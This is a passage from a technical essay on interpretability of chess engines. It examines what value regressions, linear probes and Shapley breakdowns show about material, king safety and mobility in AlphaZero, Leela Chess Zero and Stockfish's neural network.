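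Finding the same ratios is weak evidence that AlphaZero has the same concept of material as humans. Extra material helps players win, so any accurate estimate of who will win has to correlate with material, however the estimate is computed. A table listing every chess position with the average result when two strong players continue from it would be impossible to build in practice, but regressing those results on piece counts would give the queen a large weight and the pawn a small one, even though the table contains no piece values or piece counts. The regression uses only a system's outputs, so two systems with the same outputs on the sampled positions get the same weights, even if they compute those outputs differently.

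The result is still informative despite this objection. The network could have been inaccurate, with the search making up for it, but the regression shows that the network alone has learned roughly what the pieces are worth. However, this finding is about the accuracy of the network's values, and many different internal methods could produce accurate values.

A defender of the natural-concepts view could reply that AlphaZero is not a table, because its network is far too small to store an answer for every position. It trained on its own games, so most of the ChessBase positions beyond the opening must have been absent from its training. To value them well, it has to reuse some calculation that depends on which pieces are present. Adding up a fixed value for each type of piece is about the simplest such calculation, and the network's input already lists each type separately.

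The reply rules out pure memorisation, but it does not show that the network counts material. The network could value each rook according to its square, the open lines in front of it and the pieces nearby, without computing a material total. If those rooks are typically worth about five pawns, the regression will give the rook a value of about 5 whether or not the network computes that total.

The probes offer a partial test because they use the network's activations. If the network added up material and then corrected the total for other factors, we might expect the total to remain easy to recover in the layers just before the value output. McGrath and colleagues found that after 100,000 training steps, at about the time the regression weights settled, Stockfish 8's material score became less predictable from the later layers. Each side's piece counts stayed recoverable throughout. These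 findings are compatible because both sides' counts fall together as a game goes on, so a probe can predict each one fairly well and still do worse on the smaller difference between them.

This supports the objection, but not decisively. The probe tested only for Stockfish's material score, in which piece values change with the phase of the game, and AlphaZero may have a different material total. A linear probe would also miss a total that the network encodes nonlinearly.

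The piece values came out similar in separate training runs, but the preferred openings did not. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's main third moves are knight to f6 and pawn to a6. Two of four fully trained networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave the pawn move 86% and 89%. Many human experts consider the moves equally good, so choosing one over the other has little effect on results, whereas a network that valued rooks like knights would make bad exchanges and lose. Learners seem to converge when one answer leads to better game results. That supports the natural-concepts view for piece values, but the mechanism is the one the objection describes.

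Because the inputs to a regression of this kind are human concepts, it can find agreement with people or fail to find it, but it cannot reveal a concept that people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* starts from the possibility that AlphaZero also has such concepts.

The evidence supports the view that the usual piece values are largely facts about chess, which a learner has to account for to predict results well. It does not establish whether AlphaZero's network computes anything like a material count. Settling that would require changing the suspected count inside the network and checking whether the value output moved as predicted.

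### One rook in one position

A rook value of about 5 pawns summarises thousands of positions and may be badly wrong for a particular rook. To measure that rook's effect, we could remove it from the board and compare the network's values:

effect of the rook = v(position) − v(position without the rook)

The regression compares different positions, some with an extra rook and some without, rather than the same position with and without the rook. These positions also differ in many other ways. The predicted effect of a rook depends on the material balance, because tanh flattens towards both ends, but not on the rook's square.

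Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removed pieces in many combinations and averaged how much each piece changed the winning chances that Stockfish 17.1 estimated using search. In one position, a black rook blocked by pawns contributed 0.32 to Black's side, while a freer white rook contributed 0.56 to White's. These averages include many boards with other pieces missing, so they don't measure the effect of removing one rook from the actual position.

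In another of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn counted in Black's favour because it blocked White's own checkmates. A regression on piece counts cannot represent either case, since it has one weight for all rooks and one for all pawns. The difference between the two rooks would go entirely into the residual. Spinnato attributes that difference to mobility, which a regression can account for only if mobility is one of its inputs.

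## Material, mobility and king safety weights during AlphaZero's training

In the second value regression they fitted to AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues replaced the five piece counts with six standardised Stockfish 8 terms (material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space), so each weight gives the effect of being one standard deviation ahead on that term. The rest of the method stayed the same, though they describe the filter for unequal piece counts only for the earlier model. Unlike the piece-count model, the six-term model can give different predictions for two positions with the same pieces.

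### Which weights appear first

McGrath and colleagues described this fit in a preprint and a journal article, and the two accounts differ in some details.

| Term | Preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Gains weight from about 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Gain weight from about 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps and rise substantially from 32,000 |
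| Space | Late and small | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Small and negative | Briefly differs from zero at 32,000 steps, then returns to about zero |

Both accounts place material before king safety, threats and mobility, whose weights begin their main rise at about 32,000 steps. They disagree most about space, perhaps partly because the journal article dates a weight from the point where it is statistically distinguishable from zero, which can happen while the weight is still tiny.

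The journal version is better evidence because it covers three training runs, as it does for the piece values. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues repeated only the probes on a second training run. The error bars still need some care, because each run supplied three samples, which share any peculiarities of that network. If all the variation came from differences between networks, an interval that treated the nine fits as independent would be almost four times too narrow. The caption does not give the method used to calculate the error bars, which matters most for small early weights, such as the one for space at 2,000 steps.

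McGrath and colleagues published only curves for these weights, as they did for the piece values, so the order in which the weights rise is clearer than their sizes.

AlphaZero may still respond to the mix of pieces even though the weight on imbalance is near zero. Stockfish's imbalance term combines many adjustments, and the regression can only scale them together. Suppose the term were the sum of a bishop-pair bonus and a knight adjustment, uncorrelated and with equal variance. If the network's value rose with the bonus and fell at the same rate with the knight adjustment, the fitted weight on the sum would be zero.

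### Kramnik's assessment of the games

Kramnik saw AlphaZero's handling of material improve in games from the first of three pairings between checkpoints from one training run. The plan was to play 100 games per pairing.

| Pairing (training steps) | Results of the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 v 32,000 | 100 wins | Material in complex positions |
| 32,000 v 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | King safety in imbalanced positions |
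| 64,000 v 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | Which attacks will succeed |

The printed results for the last pairing account for only 80 of the 100 games. The later version scored between 62% and 82%, depending on how the other 20 ended, so it was stronger in any case.

In the middle pairing, Kramnik thought the version at 32,000 steps underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term material sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend against the attack and win with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference between the last two versions in positional play and endgames.

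Kramnik's observations agree with the regression on the order of improvements. He saw a solid grasp of material by 32,000 steps and better handling of king safety after that, when the king safety weight rises. He did not know the regression results, so they could not have influenced his assessment. But he had only four checkpoints, so he could only tell which two each improvement fell between. He also thought the version at 64,000 steps was somewhat better than its predecessor in every respect, so king safety was the most visible of several changes.

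Kramnik's comments are weaker evidence about mobility. When McGrath and colleagues connect his assessment to the regression, they group king safety, attack and defence together as issues around mobility. Stockfish's mobility term is much narrower, and Kramnik does not discuss it separately in his published assessment.

The games also involved search, which the regression leaves out. A version of AlphaZero may defend its king better because its network detects danger sooner, or because better move probabilities direct the search to the right defence. Only earlier detection would necessarily change the value output.

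Even then, a higher weight captures only part of what Kramnik described. Suppose Stockfish gives two attacks the same king safety score, but one wins and the other fails. A network that learns to tell them apart has learned something important about king safety. But if the other terms are equal, the regression gives both positions the same prediction, so the improvement goes into the residual.

### Correlated concepts

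An extra queen raises the material score, but it also attacks more squares and can join an attack on the king. Material, mobility and king safety therefore tend to rise together, and the weight on each depends on which of the others are in the model.

Suppose, in an invented linear model, the value is 0.6 times material plus 0.3 times mobility, both standardised, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. A regression that includes only mobility gives it a weight of

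0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

A side that is one standard deviation ahead in mobility is, on average, half a standard deviation ahead in material. If the model omits material, the mobility weight also includes the effect of that material lead.

| Terms in the model | Material weight | Mobility weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Material only | 0.75 | – |
| Mobility only | – | 0.60 |

The single-term weights accurately describe how the value changes with one term when the other can also change. But they are wrong as estimates of what each term contributes separately, and more data would not correct that.

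McGrath and colleagues included all six terms in one regression, which avoids this error among those six but also changes what the material weight means. It now measures the effect of extra material that brings no additional mobility, threats or king safety. An extra queen usually brings some of these, so its full effect is spread over several weights. This is one reason not to compare the material weight directly with the piece weights from the earlier regression.

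Concepts outside the list can still distort the result. The regression omits Stockfish 8's terms for pawn structure and passed pawns. Suppose one omitted term has a correlation of 0.5 with mobility, and mobility is uncorrelated with the other listed terms. If the network starts to give the omitted term a weight of 0.4, the fitted mobility weight rises by 0.2, even though the network's use of mobility hasn't changed. The correlations between concept scores are fixed because the positions are the same at every checkpoint, but the network's use of an omitted concept can change during training. The timing of that change would then appear in the curve for a listed concept.

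A similar problem arises when a listed term imperfectly measures what the network responds to, which could explain the early weight on space. A side with more pawns will often have more safe squares behind them, so space probably correlates with material. Suppose the network responds only to its own version of material, with a weight of 0.6, and that this version has a correlation of 0.9 with Stockfish's material score and 0.5 with space. If the error in Stockfish's score is unrelated to space, the regression gives Stockfish's material a weight of 0.51 and space a weight of 0.07. With 100,000 positions, a weight of 0.07 would be easy to distinguish from zero, even though this network doesn't respond to space.

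This is only a possible explanation. The published results don't include the correlations between the six terms, which would show how large such effects could be. Refitting the model with one term removed at a time would also help, because if removing one term greatly changes another's weight, that weight depends heavily on how the regression divides credit between the two.

### Growing confidence

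All the weights can also grow because the network has become more confident. The value output predicts the results of AlphaZero's own games, which contain many blunders early in training. Suppose a side that is a rook ahead scores 60% in games between weak versions and 95% in games between strong ones. The correct value outputs are 0.2 and 0.9, which require rook weights of 0.20 and 1.47. The weight grows about sevenfold, although both value outputs are exactly right for the games they predict.

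If every concept weight doubles, w·c doubles for every position, so the model still ranks all positions in the same order. The network has changed how much the listed advantages matter for the result, but their relative importance is the same. For example, if the material weight rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the bias is zero, the predicted value for a side one standard deviation ahead in material rises from 0.29 to 0.54. If the mobility weight also rises from 0.1 to 0.2, material still counts three times as much as mobility.

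Growing confidence can make concepts appear to have been learned in a particular order. The table shows invented weights with a constant ratio of 6 to 1. The margin of error is ±0.01 throughout.

| Stage of training | Material weight | Mobility weight | Material ÷ mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6 |
| Middle | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Late | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |

Material's weight is distinguishable from zero at the early stage, and mobility's only from the middle stage. Their relative importance never changed, and mobility became statistically significant later only because its weight was smaller. Dating the concepts by statistical significance would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that the network learned material first. The 2,000-step and 8,000-step dates in the journal article are open to this objection.

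Growing confidence explains the rise in king safety's weight at 32,000 steps less well. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero largely learned material and its importance between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and refined it afterwards. If confidence alone were responsible, king safety's weight would have grown in proportion to material's, but its substantial increase starts at 32,000 steps. The probes for king safety, threats and mobility also improve sharply at about that point, and a more extreme value output would not by itself raise a probe's r².

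McGrath and colleagues describe the timing less consistently for mobility. They write in their discussion of openings that the value output progressively incorporated mobility between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the same period as material. But when they describe the regression, they report that mobility's weight increased substantially at 32,000 steps and beyond. The evidence for a delay is therefore clearer for king safety than for mobility.

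Dividing each term's weight by the material weight at every checkpoint would separate relative importance from overall confidence. McGrath and colleagues similarly divided the piece weights by the pawn's weight, but they plotted the weights of the six terms without dividing them. Reporting an r² for each checkpoint would help with both the six terms and the piece counts.

### Why probes lose material in the late layers

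Probes recover Stockfish's material score less accurately from AlphaZero's late layers, which seems to conflict with the large material weight. Accuracy drops further for Stockfish's imbalance score, which can be recovered from early layers but not from the last one. McGrath and colleagues consider this loss consistent with imbalance having no direct role in the evaluation. The same reasoning would suggest a smaller role for material too, but they also find that Stockfish's material score is a strong indicator of the network's value.

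The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the network calculates its value output from the activations in the last block. Anything that correlates with the value must therefore be partly recoverable from those activations. The network passes them through a small layer that sets negative numbers to zero, then takes a weighted sum and applies tanh. If the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.6 with Stockfish's material score, it can predict material with an r² of 0.36, so a probe on the last block should do about as well. It might fall slightly short, because a linear probe cannot reproduce the step that sets negative numbers to zero.

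As long as material is strongly correlated with the value, a probe can recover at least some of it from the last layer. But the probe's r² could fall, hypothetically from 0.9 to 0.5, without any reduction in the material weight. The r² for imbalance can fall to near zero if imbalance is nearly unrelated to the value. Losing the imbalance signal is therefore informative about its role, whereas a partial drop for material is very weak evidence about whether the network uses it.

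The part of Stockfish's score that the late layers lose may consist of details AlphaZero does not need, such as Stockfish's exact piece values. Suppose these details account for a fifth of the variance in Stockfish's material score and are unrelated to everything else. If the late layers discard them, a probe could reach an r² of at most 0.8. In a regression of the value on this score alone, the weight would also fall by a fifth, for example from 0.60 to 0.48, which is still large.

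In support of this, McGrath and colleagues report in the preprint that the simple difference in piece counts becomes easier to recover with depth, while Stockfish's material score becomes harder to recover. The drop for Stockfish's score therefore can't be explained only by a difference between the two sides being harder to recover than each side's own count. AlphaZero seems to keep, and even clarify, information about who has more pieces while losing Stockfish's particular valuation of them.

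*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports related results for layers 19 to 23 of an AlphaZero network. Each score is the share of comparisons in which a direction in the activations correctly separates examples of a concept from other positions. The five concepts for individual piece types, from pawn to queen, scored 1.0 in all four layers tested. Stockfish's bishop evaluation for one side mostly scored 0.9 or 1.0, but the difference between the two sides' bishop evaluations scored only 0.4 to 0.8. This is further evidence that the late layers keep basic information about pieces better than some of Stockfish's comparisons between the two sides. However, the results for the differences are erratic, and the endgame version fell from 0.7 in layer 20 to 0.4 in layer 21.

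Probing accuracy also drops in the late layers of a very different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers for six concepts, including centre control and knight outposts (strong advanced squares for a knight). With their most accurate method, accuracy on well-defined concepts was about 80–85% in the early layers but typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15.

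Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a move from human-like thinking to "alien representations", but the probes can't establish that. A layer close to the output needs to keep only what helps the network choose a move. A concept the network has already used could therefore be hard to recover there, even though it may have affected the choice. Their standard chess positions also came from a suite of only 1,500, which is small for probes with 1,024 inputs, and none of the six concepts was material. Their results make a late drop in AlphaZero less surprising but do not explain it.

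McGrath and colleagues found that, for most concepts, probe accuracy stops improving after about the tenth of AlphaZero's twenty blocks. They infer that the later blocks either select moves or calculate features outside their list of concepts. The material weight is compatible with both possibilities, because the regression uses only the network's final value, not its intermediate steps.

### Smaller boards and an open engine

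Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, tested part of this order on two small versions of chess. They trained one network on a 4×5 board for 100 rounds of 250 games and another on a 6×6 board for 400 rounds of 500 games, both through self-play with a search like AlphaZero's. They fitted probes but did not run a value regression.

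The study tested for four yes-or-no concepts, using 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each. The score was the probe's accuracy corrected for guessing, so 50% correct counts as 0 and 100% as 1. No archive of human games exists for such small boards, so the positions came from games between many checkpoints, with random variation in the moves.

| Concept | 4×5 network | 6×6 network |
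|---|---|---|
| More pieces than the opponent | Appears first | Recoverable before training |
| Can capture the opponent's queen | Appears after about 30 rounds | Develops during training |
| Checkmate is available | Appears after about 50 rounds | Recoverable before training |
| In check | Weak throughout | Continues to develop throughout training |

On the smaller board, material comes first, as it does in AlphaZero's value regression. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest this is because material is a simple and reliable predictor of who will win. A very weak player who moves almost at random will sometimes checkmate by accident, and is more likely to do so with more pieces controlling more squares.

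Their explanation could also apply to king safety. An exposed king does little harm when the opponent doesn't know how to attack it. As AlphaZero's attacks improve, king safety becomes a better predictor of its game results, and an accurate network should give it more weight. A late rise in the king safety weight could therefore mean that the network took longer to learn the concept, or that king safety had little effect on results until then. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by regressing the results of each checkpoint's games on the same terms. If the king safety weight for results rose at the same time as the weight for value outputs, the change in the games would be the more likely cause.

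The 6×6 network does not confirm the order, because material was detectable in it before training, so an early, high score for material isn't evidence of learning. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's greater size and its skip connections, which carry information about the board through the network by adding each block's input to its output. AlphaZero's network also has skip connections, which fits the fact that its piece counts can be recovered early. The value regression avoids this problem, since none of its six weights differs significantly from zero at the start of training.

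A low probe score can also mislead. The 4×5 network drew almost all its games, the correct result with best play according to the researchers' complete search of that game. Yet their probes found at most a weak sign of whether the player to move was in check, so the network and its search reached this result without a clear linear representation of a basic fact about the position.

People treat extra material as a sign of who will win, but Hammersborg and Strümke caution that they could not guarantee their networks made the same connection. For AlphaZero, the regression at least shows that the value output rises with material.

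Hammersborg and Strümke later applied the probes to 12 checkpoints of a Leela Chess Zero network with AlphaZero's architecture (*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, 2023). For nine concepts, including having more pieces than the opponent, they found patterns very similar to those in AlphaZero. This is independent support, but the number of games per round varies in Leela's training, so they could not match its checkpoints to particular AlphaZero training steps. They also did not fit a value regression, so the study doesn't test whether Leela's king safety weight rises after its material weight.

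### Gradual curves and sudden learning

Saying that AlphaZero learned material and then king safety suggests that it acquired concepts one at a time. If it did, one might expect sudden jumps, as when a beginner learns to castle early and immediately wins more games. If the curves are all smooth and overlapping, one could reasonably object that they show a network getting better at prediction, and that the division into concepts comes from the researchers' list.

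Sudden learning can produce a smooth curve, because each weight summarises 100,000 positions. Suppose the network suddenly learns to recognise ten common kinds of exposed king, each at a different time. The king safety weight will rise in ten small increments, which may look like a continuous slope. Averaging over training runs smooths the curve further. If the weight jumps from 0 to 0.3 at 28,000 training steps in one run, 32,000 in another and 40,000 in a third, the average rises in three increments of 0.1. A network that slowly strengthened a single response to every kind of exposed king could produce much the same curve.

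The probes provide better evidence of rapid change. For many concepts, accuracy stays low until about 32,000 steps and then rises quickly. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues regard such sharp jumps as stronger evidence than a high score alone. A probe can reach a high score by combining features that happen to correlate with a concept. A sudden improvement at least shows that the network has changed in a way that makes the concept easier to recover, though the change may be in a related feature.

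AlphaZero's choice of openings also changes rapidly. For the first 25,000 steps, the network spreads its probabilities almost evenly over the legal first moves. Within about 10,000 more steps, or 1% of its training, it adopts 1.e4, advancing the king's pawn two squares, as a sensible move. The combined probability of Black's four most popular replies to 1.e4 rises from 20%, their equal share of the 20 legal moves, to 80% by 60,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues propose that AlphaZero discovers piece values, then quickly acquires basic opening knowledge, and then refines its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps.

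However, a sudden change in moves can have a gradual cause. AlphaZero trains its move probabilities to match the choices of its search, which favours moves with better values. If the estimated value of 1.e4 rises slowly from just below the alternatives to just above them, the search may shift most of its simulations to that move over a short period. The opening preferences are therefore evidence that play changed rapidly at about the time several weights rose, but they don't show that the network learned king safety or mobility in a single step.

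A network can learn concepts in order even if it learns each one gradually, by learning most of one before starting the next. The evidence for material and king safety fits this description reasonably well. Testing for sudden learning would require tracking the network's value for individual positions, such as pairs that differ mainly in the shelter around one king. AlphaZero's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, close enough to show whether the values in each pair separate suddenly or over tens of thousands of steps.

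## Stockfish's neural network compared with its hand-written evaluation

For about three years, Stockfish's code contained both a hand-written evaluation formula and a neural network, and the same search could run with either. Researchers could score any position both ways, use the formula's terms as concepts, and know exactly how those terms entered the formula's score. This comes closer to giving them a correct answer to check fitted concept weights against. AlphaZero offers no such check because it has never had a hand-written evaluation.

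### Two evaluations in one engine

Stockfish 12 introduced the neural network in 2020, and the developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023. The network's design, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), comes from shogi engines, and adopting it immediately made Stockfish about 80 Elo points stronger. According to Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), the network has to be small and fast because the search evaluates about 20 million positions per move, compared with 20,000 for AlphaZero. Each active input records a piece, its square and the square of a king. One large layer combines these inputs, and the number of pieces on the board then determines which of eight small sub-networks finishes the calculation. The network learns from a fixed set of positions with known targets, not from its own games, so Pálsson considers the order in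 which it learns concepts less relevant than for AlphaZero.

The network also has a shortcut that adds up a learned value for each piece on its square and sends the total straight to the output. This is an obvious place where Stockfish's network could compute a material count, whereas we could not tell whether AlphaZero's network computes anything like one.

The formula in Stockfish 14.1 is the sum of thirteen terms. Six have the same names as the Stockfish 8 terms that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero. The others cover passed pawns, pawn structure, the placement of knights, bishops, rooks and queens (one term each), and "winnable", which lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win. Every term has a weight of 1, but they differ in importance because, as Pálsson explains, the developers had already tuned the scale of each one. Material can reach thousands of centipawns (hundredths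 of a pawn), king safety and passed pawns can reach hundreds, and the rest are usually smaller.

### How much of the network's score the terms explain

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, took 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero. For each position, they computed the formula's terms and both evaluations without search. They then fitted a weighted sum of the terms to each evaluation by minimising squared error, without applying tanh.

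The comparison began with piece counts. Both evaluations gave values close to the textbook 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. The hand-written formula's values were slightly higher for the pieces, especially the queen, and the network's were slightly lower. Pálsson infers in his thesis that the network gives more weight to other things, such as where the pieces stand. But these values are ratios to the pawn's weight, so a network that gave pawns more weight would produce the same result.

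Pálsson and Björnsson also tried absolute error. As with AlphaZero, squared error gave lower piece values, but only slightly, and both sets were close to the textbook values. The difference may have been small partly because their regression had no tanh, which magnifies errors in large weights such as the queen's.

Unlike McGrath and colleagues, Pálsson and Björnsson report how well their concepts explain the network's evaluation, but their figures conflict. They write that the thirteen terms explain less than 50% of the evaluation's variance, and the figure in the thesis is approximately 50%. But their breakdown by term adds up to about 75%, and they give no reason for the difference.

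The breakdown uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. It adds terms to the regression one at a time, in many random orders, and averages how much each one raises r². In the earlier invented model, the value is 0.6 times material plus 0.3 times mobility, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Material alone gives an r² of 0.89, mobility alone gives 0.57, and the two together give 1. Material therefore adds 0.89 when it comes first and 0.43 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.66. Mobility gets the remaining 0.34.

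The last column of the table divides each of the network's Shapley values by their total, which makes the two evaluations easier to compare.

| Term | Formula | Network | Share of the network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55.0% |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25.0% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 2.5% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5.3% |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7.3% |
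| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3.1% |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| Other five terms | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.9% |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.749 | 100% |

Material makes up almost the same share of the total Shapley value for the formula (57%) and the network (55%), although Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on it. Material's Shapley value is lower for the network mainly because the thirteen terms together explain less of the network's score. King safety's share falls much more, from 8.6% to 2.5%. The winnable and passed-pawn terms contribute more to the network's score than to the formula's, by both Shapley value and share.

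The winnable term has a lower regression weight, relative to the other terms, for the network than for the hand-written formula, but a higher Shapley value. This can happen because a weight describes a term's effect when the others stay fixed, whereas a Shapley value also includes credit the term shares with others. Ranking concepts by weight can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how much of the evaluation they explain.

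### King safety and the positions where the evaluations disagree

The figure for king safety may be low either because attacks on the king have little effect on the network's evaluation, or because the network evaluates them differently from Stockfish's king safety term.

Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the formula and the network favoured opposite sides by a clear margin. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. In two of their examples, it favoured the attacker mainly because of king safety, while the network correctly gave the defender a slight edge. The network also detected some knight forks and pawn promotions that the formula missed unless the engine searched ahead.

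These examples favour the second explanation, but they do not measure how often the network is right, because Pálsson and Björnsson selected positions where the two evaluations clashed and inspected them by hand. Even so, a network can judge attacks well and still get a low weight on king safety. The same could be true of AlphaZero, since its king safety weight also depends on a definition that Stockfish's programmers wrote.

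Probes gave similar results. Pálsson and Björnsson tried to recover eight of the hand-written evaluation's terms, both from the network's inputs and from the output of its first hidden layer. After that layer, material was the easiest to recover, and threats and king safety were the hardest. The "winnable" and "passed pawns" terms became easier to recover as pieces left the board.

All eight terms were easier to recover after the first layer than from the inputs. The r² for winnable more than quadrupled, while the r² for space barely changed. Pálsson and Björnsson take the improvement as a sign that the network is learning to represent these concepts. They may be right, but the layer mostly computes weighted sums of the inputs, which a linear probe can already do. The extra accuracy must come from clipping each sum to a fixed range, or from the probe having fewer weights to estimate. A probe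 on the inputs must fit more than 20,000 weights from 100,000 positions. Probing the same layer with its weights randomized would help show how much of the improvement comes from training.

### Measuring importance by hiding positions

A probe's accuracy is often taken as a sign of how important a concept is to the network. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024) by measuring importance in a different way. They trained one Stockfish network normally and six others on restricted data. For each restricted network, the training program skipped any position that had a particular feature and drew another. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, and they measured the feature's importance by the Elo points it lost.

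This experiment would be far too expensive with AlphaZero. Pálsson could train a Stockfish network in about 12 hours on one graphics card.

| Positions hidden during training | Score against the regular version | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
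| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last feature was a control, invented because it should be irrelevant to who is winning. Pálsson and Björnsson then probed the regular network's second layer for all six features, using a million positions from human games on Lichess. They compared a linear probe with two more flexible kinds, one built from decision trees and the other a small neural network.

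The table gives the correlation between each probe's results and the Elo losses. The second column uses the probe's accuracy on the regular network. The third uses how much that accuracy falls on the network trained without the feature.

| Type of probe | Accuracy | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 |

In his thesis, Pálsson describes probing and importance as "only moderately correlated". A correlation of 0.69 means that linear probe accuracy accounts for about 48% of the variation in Elo loss. For example, the probes recovered the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, but hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo by more than twice as much as hiding the knight pair.

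With only six features, the correlations are very uncertain. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of −0.28 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69 and 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The bishop and knight pairs are enough to show that accuracy is an unreliable guide to importance, but the study is too small to establish how strong the relationship is in general, or that the fall in accuracy is a reliably better guide. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they need more concepts.

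Elo loss is also an imperfect measure of a concept's importance. When Pálsson and Björnsson regressed the restricted network's evaluation on piece counts, its queen was worth only about half a pawn less than the regular network's. The restricted network had apparently learned most of the queen's value from the remaining positions, perhaps including those with two queens against one. The loss of 32 Elo points therefore measures the effect of missing the hidden training examples, not the full benefit of learning the queen's value. A network that gave queens no value would lose far more. As Pálsson and Björnsson point out, hiding the positions may also have removed examples of related concepts.

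Still, the same experiment provides some support for value regression, because the fitted piece values changed when Pálsson and Björnsson changed what the networks could learn. The second bishop's value was lower for the network trained without examples of a bishop-pair advantage. Withholding knight-pair advantages instead raised the second knight's value, and withholding rook-pair advantages made little difference.

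### Readable, predictive and used

These studies help separate three claims about a concept: that it can be read from the network's activations, that it predicts the network's evaluation, and that the network uses it to calculate that evaluation.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence from Stockfish's network |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe recovers the concept in new positions | Strong for material, weak for threats and king safety |
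| Predictive | The concept improves a regression's predictions of the evaluation | Material and winnable contribute most |
| Used | Changing the network's internal signal for the concept changes the evaluation as expected | Only indirect evidence, from hiding positions during training |

A concept can be readable from a network without affecting its evaluation, as piece counts are in AlphaZero's untrained network. Even if a concept predicts the evaluation, it may only be correlated with something else the network uses.

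A network could use a concept that does not predict its evaluation. For example, opposite-coloured bishops make a draw more likely when few other pieces are left, so a good evaluation should move towards zero. Suppose a network halves its score in all such endings. A score of +2 pawns falls to +1, and a score of −2 rises to −1. If both cases are equally common, the average change is zero. A regression with a separate term for opposite-coloured bishops would then give that term a weight of about zero, even though the network uses the concept in every one of these positions.

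Pálsson acknowledges in his thesis that a regression of this kind finds concepts that give one side an advantage, and can miss information that affects both players in the same way. Stockfish's winnable term avoids this problem because its adjustment depends on which side is ahead.

A low score on a linear probe doesn't prove that a concept is unreadable either. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct the board from them. By the end of training, its reconstructions were 99.7% accurate. During training, the reconstructed boards showed more reliably whether White had a queen, but a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting this. The numbers still contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't recover. A neural-network probe followed the improvement much better. A similar change could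 explain part of the late-layer drop in probe accuracy for AlphaZero's material score.

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires intervening in it after training. Sandmann and colleagues did something similar with Leela Chess Zero. They shifted its activations in a direction that made reducing the opponent's threats count for less in its choice of moves. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random directions had less effect. This is evidence that Leela's move choices depend on something related to threats, but it does not establish that Leela uses a particular concept. They chose each direction for its effect on the moves, not because it encoded Stockfish's threats score, and they did not test the effect on Leela's value output.

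A researcher could start with a probe for king safety in the first layer of Stockfish's network, then shift the activations so that the probe's reading rises by a set amount while the readings for material, mobility and the other terms stay the same. If the network uses that signal, its evaluation should also rise, and by more than it does after random shifts of the same size. The researcher could then compare the rise with king safety's regression weight. A large weight with no rise would suggest that the regression had attributed the effect of something else to king safety.

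Material would need a different test because of the shortcut to the output. Editing activations in the main part of the network would not change the shortcut's total, so the evaluation could stay the same even if the network uses material.

Removing a concept is harder than shifting it. Pálsson and Björnsson cite work in which erasing a concept using a probe left some of it behind or damaged other useful information. In networks with many layers, later layers can also recover what an earlier edit removed.

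### Checking the method against known weights

Researchers can also use Stockfish's hand-written formula to test value regression itself, because they know what weights the regression should find. The easiest test fits all thirteen terms to the formula's score. Since the terms add up exactly to that score, the regression should reach an r² of 1 and give each term a weight of 1, however strongly the terms are correlated, unless one term is an exact combination of the others.

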